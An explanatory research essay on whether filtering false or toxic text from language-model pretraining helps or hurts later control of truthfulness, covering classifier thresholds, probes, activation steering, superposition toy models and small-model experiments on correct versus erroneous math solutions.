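# Does filtering false or toxic text from pretraining help or hurt controllable truthfulness?

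## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models learn to write by predicting text in very large collections, mostly copied from the public web. These collections include insults, hate speech, rumours and errors. Developers usually remove some of this material before training because a model trained on it may repeat it. But a model trained without any such text may fail to recognise it, and developers may then find it harder to steer the model away from it.

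Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, describe an apparent dilemma for anyone who considers only the untuned model. Too much toxic text makes it toxic, but too little limits its abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, raise the more specific concern that a model might need to know the unwanted material to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. They credit this idea to Jeff Wu, who wrote about it in 2021.

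The question is whether filtering helps or hurts *controllable truthfulness*. This term covers how far developers can make a model state what is true after pretraining, and how much doing so weakens its other abilities. Most of the relevant experiments tested toxicity rather than truth, so applying their results to truthfulness requires care.

### From corpus to finished model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the text. In *pretraining*, the next and longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to improve the prediction. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples produces a *base model*, which continues text in the style of whatever precedes it. The opening of an encyclopedia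 entry will usually lead to more encyclopedia text, and the opening of a forum quarrel to more quarrelling. A base model has no particular tendency towards truth, since people write down popular myths as well as corrections of them.

*Post-training* is everything developers do to the base model after pretraining to shape its behaviour. They may fine-tune it on example answers, or reward the outputs human raters prefer. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and post-training needs much less. A developer can therefore revise a fine-tuning set fairly easily, but cannot easily restore a kind of text that a filter removed before pretraining.

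### How a filter works

*Filtering* means removing documents or tokens from a corpus because a rule or a classifier marks them as unwanted. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists a typical sequence: drop pages whose web addresses contain banned words, drop pages that are very short, very long, repetitive or contain few letters and digits, then keep pages that a language classifier identifies as English at a threshold of 0.65. These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Only the banned-word rule concerns offensive content, and none of the rules concerns truth.

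Word lists also work on the text itself, but a word list cannot tell a slur from a news report that quotes the slur. Many developers therefore use a classifier, a small model trained on labelled texts, which gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes whatever scores above it. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 50 toxic ones, and the classifier is decent but imperfect. With invented but plausible counts, three thresholds might give this:

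| Remove scores above | Toxic removed | Toxic missed | Harmless lost | Toxic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 49 | 1 | 151 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches nine more toxic documents but also removes 131 more harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of toxic documents that the filter catches (40%, 80% and 98% going down the table), and *precision* is the share of removed documents that are toxic (91%, 67% and about 25%). For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). That rule would pick 0.5 in the invented corpus. The rule is only a convention, and a lower threshold suits a developer who worries more about missing toxic text than about losing good text.

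The harmless documents that a filter removes tend to discuss sensitive subjects, and audits of real filters have looked at whose writing is removed. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing post-training data, uses two thresholds to handle uncertain cases. By default it accepts samples that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5, and can send the rest to a larger language model for another check. It recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social-science text.

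Some developers remove a fixed percentage of documents instead of using a fixed score cutoff. For a multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, scored web documents with it, and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. This is simple to run, but it removes 5% of the documents in a language whether 1% or 10% of them are toxic.

A filter can also act on parts of a document. If one paragraph of a long page is bad, a document filter must drop the whole page or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford, who study the removal of medical knowledge, compare document filtering with two ways of filtering single tokens. With *loss masking*, the unwanted token stays in the context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. The difference matters for the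 question of exposure because a model trained with loss masking has, in a sense, still seen the bad text.

Developers can also vary how much bad text a model is trained on, rather than either keeping or discarding all of it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, then uses about a thousand small training runs to estimate how often to sample from each combination. The pipeline keeps some low-quality text on the grounds that much of the input a model receives in use will be messy.

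### Falsehood and toxicity

*Toxicity* means rude, hateful or abusive language. Researchers usually measure it as the score of an automatic classifier; Li and colleagues, for instance, adopt the definition built into the Perspective API, a widely used scoring service. *Falsehood* is a matter of what a statement claims, whatever its tone. All four combinations occur:

| | Polite | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
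| **True** | "Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain." | "The Earth orbits the Sun, you moron." |
| **False** | "A daily dose of vitamin C prevents measles." | "Nobody ever landed on the Moon, you idiots." |

A toxicity filter would remove both insults, including the correct astronomy in them. It would keep the advice about vitamin C, the sentence most likely to harm a reader.

Developers often filter pretraining data for toxicity but rarely for falsehood. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for excluding harmful content into eight kinds, including word lists, blocked websites, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and reliance on authoritative sources. None of the eight checks whether a document's claims are true, although a preference for sources such as Wikipedia probably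 helps indirectly. The reports for several well-known models mention no method, so unpublished truth filters may exist.

The main obstacle to filtering false text is that wording alone doesn't show whether a claim is true. A classifier can learn much of the vocabulary of abuse from examples, but "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" have the same tone and differ by one word. The date matters too, because "The United Kingdom belongs to the European Union" was true in 2015 and is false now. Context also matters, since a page that debunks a rumour has to state it, and a novel contains many literally false sentences that deceive nobody. A truth filter would need to determine what each passage asserts, as of what date, and whether it is true, for billions of documents. People do attempt this on a small scale. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes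 a pipeline that removes incorrect claims from documents about particular subjects and joins the remaining claims into a fine-tuning set, but such sets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

Filtering for "quality" does not necessarily remove false text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high quality" has no settled definition for pretraining data. In practice, the term often means resemblance to a reference collection. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was a classifier that separated books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it and could not detect a difference between its scores for news outlets with good and bad records on facts. This is unsurprising, because the classifier sees only words and short phrases, and an unreliable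 outlet can still write like a newspaper. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) warns against treating misinformation as just a data quality problem.

The classifier in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, may be the closest thing to a truth filter in ordinary pretraining. Its training labels came from a prompt that covered accuracy, but also clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, so a fluent, well-organised falsehood could do well on most of these criteria.

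### Three outcomes

Studies of filtering measure different things, and a filter can improve one and worsen another. The simplest to measure is the *output of the base model*. Researchers give the model questions or the beginnings of sentences, then compare its answers with known facts or score its continuations for toxicity.

*Detection* is the model's ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, or false text from true. Researchers can test it by asking the model to classify text or by examining the model's internal activity. The two methods may give different results, since a model can represent information internally that doesn't appear in its answers.

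*Control* is measured by how much bad behaviour remains after post-training, prompting or some other intervention, for a given drop in the model's general ability. The measure has to include this drop because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood but is useless. Li and colleagues track the drop by the rise in the model's error when it predicts ordinary web text, but a test of general knowledge could also be used.

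It also matters whether a study reports how much post-training reduces false answers or how many remain afterward. For example, a filtered model might give false answers to 10% of questions before post-training and 8% after, while an unfiltered model goes from 20% to 12%. The unfiltered model improves more but still gives more false answers. If its rate had fallen to 4% instead, all else equal, exposure to the unfiltered text would have helped.

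### Probes, linear directions and steering

A language model computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for every token at every layer. Each list, *h*, defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as its sentiment, varies along a straight line in this space, called a *linear direction*.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from a model's activations. Researchers run labelled sentences through the model, record the activations *h*, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. They then test the probe on new sentences. High accuracy means that the information can be read easily from the activations, but it does not prove that the model uses that information when it writes.

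The weights *w* themselves give a direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes another common way to get one, which needs no classifier: take the average activation over one set of texts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. For truth the calculation would be

*v* = average *h* on true statements − average *h* on false statements.

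*Steering* uses the direction to change the output. While the model runs, a small program replaces the activation *h* with

*h′ = h + αv*,

where α is a number that the researcher sets. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses this plain form: the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way the push goes. The scale of α means little outside a particular model and vector. In that paper the values run to 2,000 for one model and 200 for another, whereas in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) anything beyond 0.4 turned the responses into gibberish. *Inference-time intervention*, or ITI, applies the same idea to selected attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Its inventors first used it to make answers more truthful.

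Why steering has a cost follows from the formula. Let *v* be the direction for truth and *u* the direction for something unrelated, such as formality, both of length 1. After steering, the reading along *u* is

*u·h′ = u·h + α(u·v)*.

If the two directions are at right angles, *u·v* is zero and formality does not change. If *u·v* is 0.8, a push of 10 units towards truth also moves formality by 8. This overlap between the directions of different features is called *entanglement*. The less entangled a feature is, the harder we can push on it before the model's other abilities get worse.

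### The exposure hypothesis and its rival

The *exposure hypothesis* holds that a model must see some bad text in training to recognise and reject it later. The rival view is that less bad text in means less bad text out, after post-training as well as before it. As predictions:

| Outcome | Exposure hypothesis | Rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the base model | More bad text in the corpus, more bad output | The same |
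| Detection | Improves with exposure | Changes little, or post-training can supply what is missing |
| Control at equal cost | A model that saw some bad text ends with less bad output | A filtered model ends with as little or less |

Both views predict that filtering makes the base model cleaner, so studies that find this can't show which view is right. The views disagree about the other two rows, mostly the last, because better detection is of little use here unless it leads to better control.

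The argument for exposing a model to toxic text is that, with more examples of a property, the model may represent it along a clearer direction that overlaps less with others. Developers could then steer harder along that direction with the same side effects. An experiment that mixed posts from the forum 4chan into clean text was designed to test this argument. Li and colleagues make the claim only for amounts of toxic data up to some threshold.

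The cases for keeping and for removing such text can both start from the premise that post-training tends to hide unwanted behaviour rather than erase it. Li and colleagues reason that if knowledge of toxicity survives post-training anyway, one may as well strengthen it so that the model can better detect when its own output is toxic. Rathi and Radford, who are concerned with dangerous knowledge, argue that it is safer if the model never learns it, because an attacker can bring back whatever post-training failed to erase.

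Unlike insults, false statements compete with facts. "Vitamin C prevents measles" and "vaccination prevents measles" answer the same question, and each copy of the false statement in the corpus makes the model slightly more likely to give the wrong answer. Removing falsehoods could therefore help simply by improving the model's factual knowledge. But training only on true statements would do little to make a model represent truth, because a property that never varies does not help predict the next word. Experiments on toxicity alone cannot show which effect is larger.

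## Toy models of how a network learns to represent rare or false text

The exposure hypothesis assumes that rare properties get more entangled directions, and that a model needs some false text to form a useful direction for truth. These assumptions are hard to test in a large model, because nobody knows how many features it represents or which statements in its corpus are false. Small artificial settings avoid both problems. Li and colleagues studied rarity in a network with four dimensions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied truth in a network that learns a few hundred invented facts (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025).

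### Why directions overlap

In this literature, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French. Each feature is represented as a direction. Four dimensions have room for only four directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. This is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains only a few of them. This lets the networks store more features, with some interference between them.

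Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ each have length 1 and are 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation is *w*₁. Reading it along *w*₁ gives 1, and along either of the others gives −½. A network that sets negative readings to zero, as many do, recovers the input exactly. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions add to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

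Superposition therefore adds little error as long as overlapping features rarely occur together. But steering along one feature can erase another even if the two rarely occur together. For example, adding 2*w*₁ to an activation that contains feature 2 at strength 1 lowers the reading along *w*₂ from 1 to 0.

### Entanglement and the Welch bound

To compare features, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

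*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where every direction *v* has length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies on the same line as one of them. The absolute value is there because opposite directions interfere just as much as identical ones: raising one reading lowers the other.

Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the squared overlaps between all pairs (counting each pair twice) must add up to at least *N*(*N* − *M*)/*M*. With 12 features in 4 dimensions that is 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24. There are 12 × 11 = 132 such pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least 24 ÷ 132, or about 0.18. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average, which is 0.43. In general,

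largest overlap ≥ √[(*N* − *M*) / (*M*(*N* − 1))],

and this is the *Welch bound*.

Li and colleagues also treat 0.43 as a minimum for the average entanglement, but the inequality applies only to the largest overlap in the set. Even that overlap can't get as low as 0.43 here, since the best possible arrangement of 12 directions in 4 dimensions has a largest overlap of 0.5. Directions chosen at random would have much higher entanglement, typically about 0.86.

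### A rare pattern among common ones

Li and colleagues generated their training data with Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each of their three chains is cyclic, repeating the same four symbols in its own fixed order, such as A, B, C, D or A, C, D, B. Because the chains share their symbols, predicting what follows A requires information about which chain produced it. Each chain has four distinct sequences, one for each starting symbol, and each sequence counts as a feature, for a total of 12.

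The network was a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of only four dimensions. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer receives, modifies and passes on. The researchers made one chain rare and trained networks on a series of corpora with an increasing share of data from that chain. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds and used probes to find the direction of every feature.

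The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled when the chain supplied little data, but their entanglement dropped sharply and approached that of the common features as the chain supplied more.

This result supports the claim that rarity makes a feature harder to isolate, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is in a large model. Entanglement cannot exceed 1, so the whole improvement was between 0.8 and 1, and even 0.8 is close to what random directions would give. The network was so crowded that no feature would have been easy to steer.

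Improving how a network represents one feature can also leave less room for others. Shi and colleagues describe a measure of how much of the space each feature has to itself. For directions of length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. A feature at right angles to the rest has a share of 1, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Twelve features in four dimensions therefore have an average share of at most one third. Once the total reaches its maximum, a larger share for one feature means smaller shares for others. Adding toxic text might therefore make toxicity easier to steer but some other property harder to steer.

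A newer toy model supports the direction of the result. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks to compress 10,000 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When some features occurred more often than others, the common ones took up more dimensions and had less interference. In narrow networks, many of the rarer features had no direction, and they gained one only as the networks got wider.

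The networks leave out sufficiently rare features because doing so produces less error overall. Leaving a feature out causes an error only when that feature occurs, while including it adds interference with all the others. This is a more drastic possibility than the one Li and colleagues found, because developers can't steer along a direction that doesn't exist. However, the networks in this study only reconstruct their input, and an error on one feature counts as much as an equal error on any other. In a language model, a rare property may matter a great deal for predicting the text where it occurs.

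Two studies suggest that frequency also matters in ordinary language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. Throughout pretraining, linear representations of a relation correlated strongly with how often its subjects and objects appeared together in the corpus. Some other difference between common and rare facts could contribute to this correlation.

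A model may need only a modest amount of text to form a direction for a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for several character traits from checkpoints saved during OLMo-3's training. The directions could already steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining. How early each one emerged, and how strong its effect became, depended on how common and how simple the trait was in the data. The order in which they emerged agrees with the toy models. Their early emergence suggests that an ordinary web corpus contains far more examples of these traits than a model needs to form a direction, although this may not hold for a trait that a filter had targeted.

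### Why tracking truth can improve prediction

A network represents a property only if doing so lowers its training error. Representing toxicity helps because an abusive sentence makes abusive words more likely in the next one. It is less obvious why a model that only predicts text should represent whether a statement is true.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can then raise the probability of the second.

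To test whether this is enough to produce a truth direction, they invented a set of facts in which every subject *x* has one correct answer *g*(*x*). A training example consists of a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the full list of answers. No wording distinguishes the two cases, so the network can tell them apart only by checking the first answer against what it has learnt.

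We can calculate the benefit of doing so. Suppose there are *K* possible answers and the network has memorised all the facts. When it predicts the second answer, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that appeared.

If the network knows whether the sequence is true, it loses nothing on true sequences. On false ones every answer is equally likely, so it loses log₂ *K* bits. Its average loss is

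(1 − ρ) log₂ *K*.

A network that does not know must hedge. It gives a probability of about ρ to the correct answer and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all *K* answers. When *K* is large, it loses −log₂ ρ on a true sequence and log₂ *K* − log₂(1 − ρ) on a false one. Its average loss is

−ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ)[log₂ *K* − log₂(1 − ρ)].

Subtracting the first average from this one leaves

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

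which is the *binary entropy* of ρ, the uncertainty of a single yes-or-no event with probability ρ.

| ρ | False sequences | Average gain from tracking truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1 | none | 0 |

The average gain shrinks quickly as false text becomes rare, but most of the gain comes from a few examples. At ρ = 0.99, a network that recognises a false sequence saves log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, on that prediction.

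The formula also gives a rough estimate of a truth filter's effect. Suppose 1% of the sequences are false and a filter removes 90% of them. That raises ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 and reduces the benefit of tracking truth to a seventh of its previous value.

### How a mismatch becomes a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified one-layer network. Each token has its own coordinate, and attention weights all tokens so far equally. Training adjusts a single matrix, which determines what each token contributes to the activation.

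After training, "France" adds a positive amount of Paris, the answer it goes with, and a negative amount of itself to the activation. "Paris" adds a positive amount of France and a negative amount of itself, so the contributions largely cancel when the two occur together. If "Rome" follows "France" instead, the activation retains positive amounts of Paris and Italy and negative amounts of France and Rome. A false pair therefore leaves an activation with a larger norm than a true pair does.

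Length alone does not give a linear direction, however. Swapping the answers in two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, makes two false pairs. In this network, each activation is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the answer. The true pairs and the false pairs each contain every subject and answer once, so their activations have the same total. A linear probe's readings must therefore also have the same total for the true pairs as for the false pairs, so they cannot be positive for both true pairs and negative for both false ones.

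*Normalisation*, a standard component of transformers that divides each activation by its length, lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones. Suppose every activation has a constant part of size 1, such as a marker for the position in the sequence. If a true pair leaves nothing else, the length is 1 and the constant part stays at 1. If a false pair leaves a remainder of length √3 at right angles to the constant part, the total length is √(1 + 3) = 2, and the constant part shrinks to 0.5. A probe that reads only the constant part can then separate true from false with a threshold of 0.75. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the position of the first answer, their simplified network has no linear separator without normalisation and has one with it.

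Normalisation also links the truth signal to the network's predictions. After a true pair, normalisation leaves the evidence for the second answer relatively strong, so the network predicts confidently. After a false pair, that evidence is weaker and competes with leftover signal from the first fact. The paper proves that the correct second answer is then only tied for most likely.

### Memorising first, then separating

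In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters, including the attention and the representation of each token. The standard network had one layer, 256 dimensions, 512 subjects and 512 answers, with ρ = 0.99. During training, they fitted probes to test whether the activations separated true sequences from false ones.

The network learnt in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches it memorised the facts and predicted the correct answer on more than 99% of true sequences. It was then just as confident on false sequences, where the correct answer hardly ever appeared. A linear separation between true and false emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to give the correct answer a lower probability on false sequences, which reduced its loss.

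The order makes sense, because a network cannot distinguish "France, Rome" from a true statement before it has learnt that the answer is Paris. By the time the separation appeared, the network had been trained on about a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false. Few of the false sequences could have taught it anything about truth while it was still learning the facts.

The result held for most combinations of network width and number of facts. The exception was the narrowest network, which had 32 dimensions. This is consistent with the superposition account, in which a network with too few dimensions does not represent properties that have a small average benefit, but the researchers do not test that explanation.

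### Training with no false text

The results most relevant to filtering are those where false sequences are very rare. As ρ rose, the truth direction took longer to appear, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. At that rate, a full training run of 50,000 batches of 128 sequences contains about 6,400 false sequences, or roughly a dozen per subject. At ρ = 1, with no false sequences, no truth direction formed.

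This looks like strong support for the exposure hypothesis, though very little exposure is enough. Attention explains the failure at ρ = 1. If every sequence is true, the first fact doesn't help predict the second answer, so the network learns to attend only to the second subject. Information about the first pair then never reaches the place where it could affect the prediction.

The stripped-down network, by contrast, has fixed attention, so it cannot ignore the first fact. Ravfogel and colleagues found that it forms a truth direction even at ρ = 1, and that it becomes less confident after a false pair although its training data contained none. In their mathematical analysis, too, the cancelling pattern arises from learning true facts through a normalisation layer.

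Real language models train their attention, like the version of the toy model that needed some false text. But a real model trained only on true statements would still have to attend to its context, because earlier sentences in ordinary writing help predict later ones through things like topic, names and style. In that respect it would be more like the network with fixed attention. The failure at ρ = 1 may therefore be due more to the artificial data, in which consecutive facts have nothing else in common, than to the absence of falsehoods.

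A real filter would also never reach ρ = 1, because it would miss some false statements. The result at ρ = 0.999 suggests that these could be enough, given sufficient training.

The experiment also complicates the argument for keeping false text. After a false statement, the network trained only on true sequences still gives the correct answer, because it ignores what came before. The network that has learnt to track truth gives the correct answer a lower probability, because it has learnt that errors come in groups. Exposure to false text therefore improves detection but makes the base model's output worse. It improves control only if steering can more than make up for that loss. The toy experiment does not compare the two networks under steering, because Ravfogel and colleagues tried steering only in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model.

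### Whether false statements cluster in real text

The argument also depends on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis holding outside the toy world. Ravfogel and colleagues checked it on documents in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened, possible, or certain not to have happened. They kept only the certain cases, 71,274 event mentions in 2,913 documents.

Of these mentions, 2.09% were labeled "certain-false". If such mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same document both had that label would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between documents than chance would produce. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions cluster.

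The labels do not support that conclusion, because they do not mark false assertions. In *MAVEN-Fact*, which introduced the labels, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was unable to stop in time. The stopping is labeled certain-false because it did not happen, but the sentence reporting this may be true. A false claim stated as fact would get the opposite label.

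The source of the documents makes the problem worse. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but the underlying collection comes from English Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*). Almost a third of the articles are about military conflicts, and others are about hurricanes and concert tours. An article about a cancelled tour will naturally mention several concerts that never took place. The statistics show that some articles discuss more non-events than others, but the statements in those articles could all still be true.

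The hypothesis remains plausible. Conspiracy sites repeat many false claims, and reference works make relatively few. Llama-3-8B also gives correct answers a lower probability after false sentences, as expected if false claims clustered together in its training text. But nobody can tell from these documents how strong the clustering is. In the toy world it was perfect, because the two answers were always either both correct or both random. With a weaker link between neighbouring statements, the gain from tracking truth would be smaller than *H*(ρ).

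### From invented symbols to sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues moved closer to real text by using CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about topics such as where people work and which languages they speak. They made a false version of each statement by replacing its answer with another of the same type. They then trained small transformers on pairs of statements, both true or both false, with ρ = 0.99. Unlike the toy networks, these models had two attention heads and the additional layers found in ordinary transformers.

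The networks again memorised the facts first, then developed a linear separation between true and false sequences and became less certain on the false ones. By the end of training, the last layer separated the two almost perfectly.

The mechanism therefore does not depend on single-token facts or a one-layer network. But the researchers supplied the clustering themselves and trained each network on only one relation. A direction that separates true from false statements about workplaces may not work for statements about languages or medicine. Steering a model towards truth in general requires a direction that works across subjects, and this experiment did not test whether one forms.

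The explanation based on normalisation may not carry over either. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a language model trained on a broad collection of text, Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth signal that built up gradually over many layers, and no evidence that normalisation created it. The two phases were also less distinct, since the separation began to improve while the model was still memorising facts. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, which seems right.

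The most important difference between the toy world and real text is the meaning of "true". In the toy world, the correct answer to a question is the one the network has seen most often. A network trained this way on real text would represent a popular myth as true if the myth appeared more often than its correction. A direction learnt from such data might mark agreement with the corpus rather than truth, and steering along it could make the model repeat common errors with more confidence.

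The errors are also unusually easy to recognise. A random wrong answer is different each time, so no false fact is repeated often enough to compete with the correct one. Real text often repeats the same error, and a model can memorise it. Random errors are therefore the most favourable case for keeping false text in pretraining, because the network learns to recognise falsehood without learning anything false. Training on repeated errors could damage the memory of facts that this recognition depends on.

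Finally, Ravfogel and colleagues trained and tested the probes on sets in which half of the sequences were true, an advantage that a model in use does not have. Balanced sets are a sensible way to test whether the information is present, but they can exaggerate how useful it would be for detecting false statements. Suppose a probe classifies 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones correctly, and 100 out of 10,000 statements are false. It would flag 95 of the false statements but also 495 of the true ones, so only 16% of the statements it flagged would be false.

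## Small models trained on correct and incorrect answers

The false answers in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world were random, but real corpora also contain popular errors, which recur in the same form on many pages. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error by training small transformers on math problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a false one.

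Each corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. In the corpus with random errors, the false solution might have a mistake in the last step and end with 2*x* + 11. In the corpus with consistent errors, all false solutions to problems of this type followed one wrong rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which here gives 2*x* + 5. Correct and false solutions were equally common and had the same format, so a model couldn't use frequency or format to tell them apart.

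### A flaw in the usual test

Researchers usually show such a model a correct and a false solution to the same problem, and count how often it gives the correct one a higher probability. This measure is misleading when the error can take several forms. Suppose a model has learnt only that half of the solutions are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten errors. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. Because the correct solution is always ten times as probable as the error it is compared with, the model scores 100%, even though it has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data.

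Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) ÷ [*P*(correct) + the sum of *P*(false) over all possible errors].

The model in the example gets 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. The neutral value is 50% however many errors are possible, so a share above 50% means that the model favours correct solutions.

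The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest models favoured correct solutions by 9 points, compared with the 37 implied by the pairwise test. The smaller models showed no preference. Very small models also spread probability over strings they have never seen, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. This spread could hide a small preference for correct solutions. On a second corpus, which did not give both a correct and a false solution for each problem, a preference appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

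When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. They gave it the higher probability slightly less than half the time because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, they did so 46.7% to 49.3% of the time.

Half of the solutions in the corpus are false, so a model that predicted it perfectly would score exactly 50%, and the training objective does not reward a higher score. The extra 9 points must come from the way the models learn. A plausible reason is that one procedure gives all the correct answers, while a model has to memorise each random error separately.

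### Two withdrawn experiments and an exception

Krestnikov originally expected that the more information it takes to describe a set of errors, the more a model would favour the correct answers. He built two experiments to test this, but later withdrew both as evidence for it.

The first used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The pairwise score rose because the models divided the same probability between two errors. With ten rules, the pairwise score reached 90% while the share fell to 38.7%.

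The second experiment used a single rule that added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication, and varied the size of the table. In the largest models, increasing the table from one number to 64 raised the correct solution's score against the one error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%. When every error that the table allowed was counted, the score fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Here too, the models had spread their probability over errors they could not tell apart.

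The smallest table in this experiment is an exception to the main result. It contains only one number, so the rule always adds the same constant, making it as consistent as a false rule can be. With lengths matched, models still favored the correct solution, at 55.6% with 86 million parameters and 62.6% with 3.5 million. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether models discount an error.

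### Errors that the model can predict

A further experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed how the corpus chose among them. In one version the choice was random. In another it depended on a single digit in the problem, which a model can learn. Krestnikov used larger models with a newer design for this, and tested them on problems that they had not seen:

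| Share of the correct solution | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Error chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No errors in the corpus | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

At 474 million parameters, making the error predictable lowered the share from about 5 points above neutral to 7 below. When the digit rule used the sum of two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share was close to neutral.

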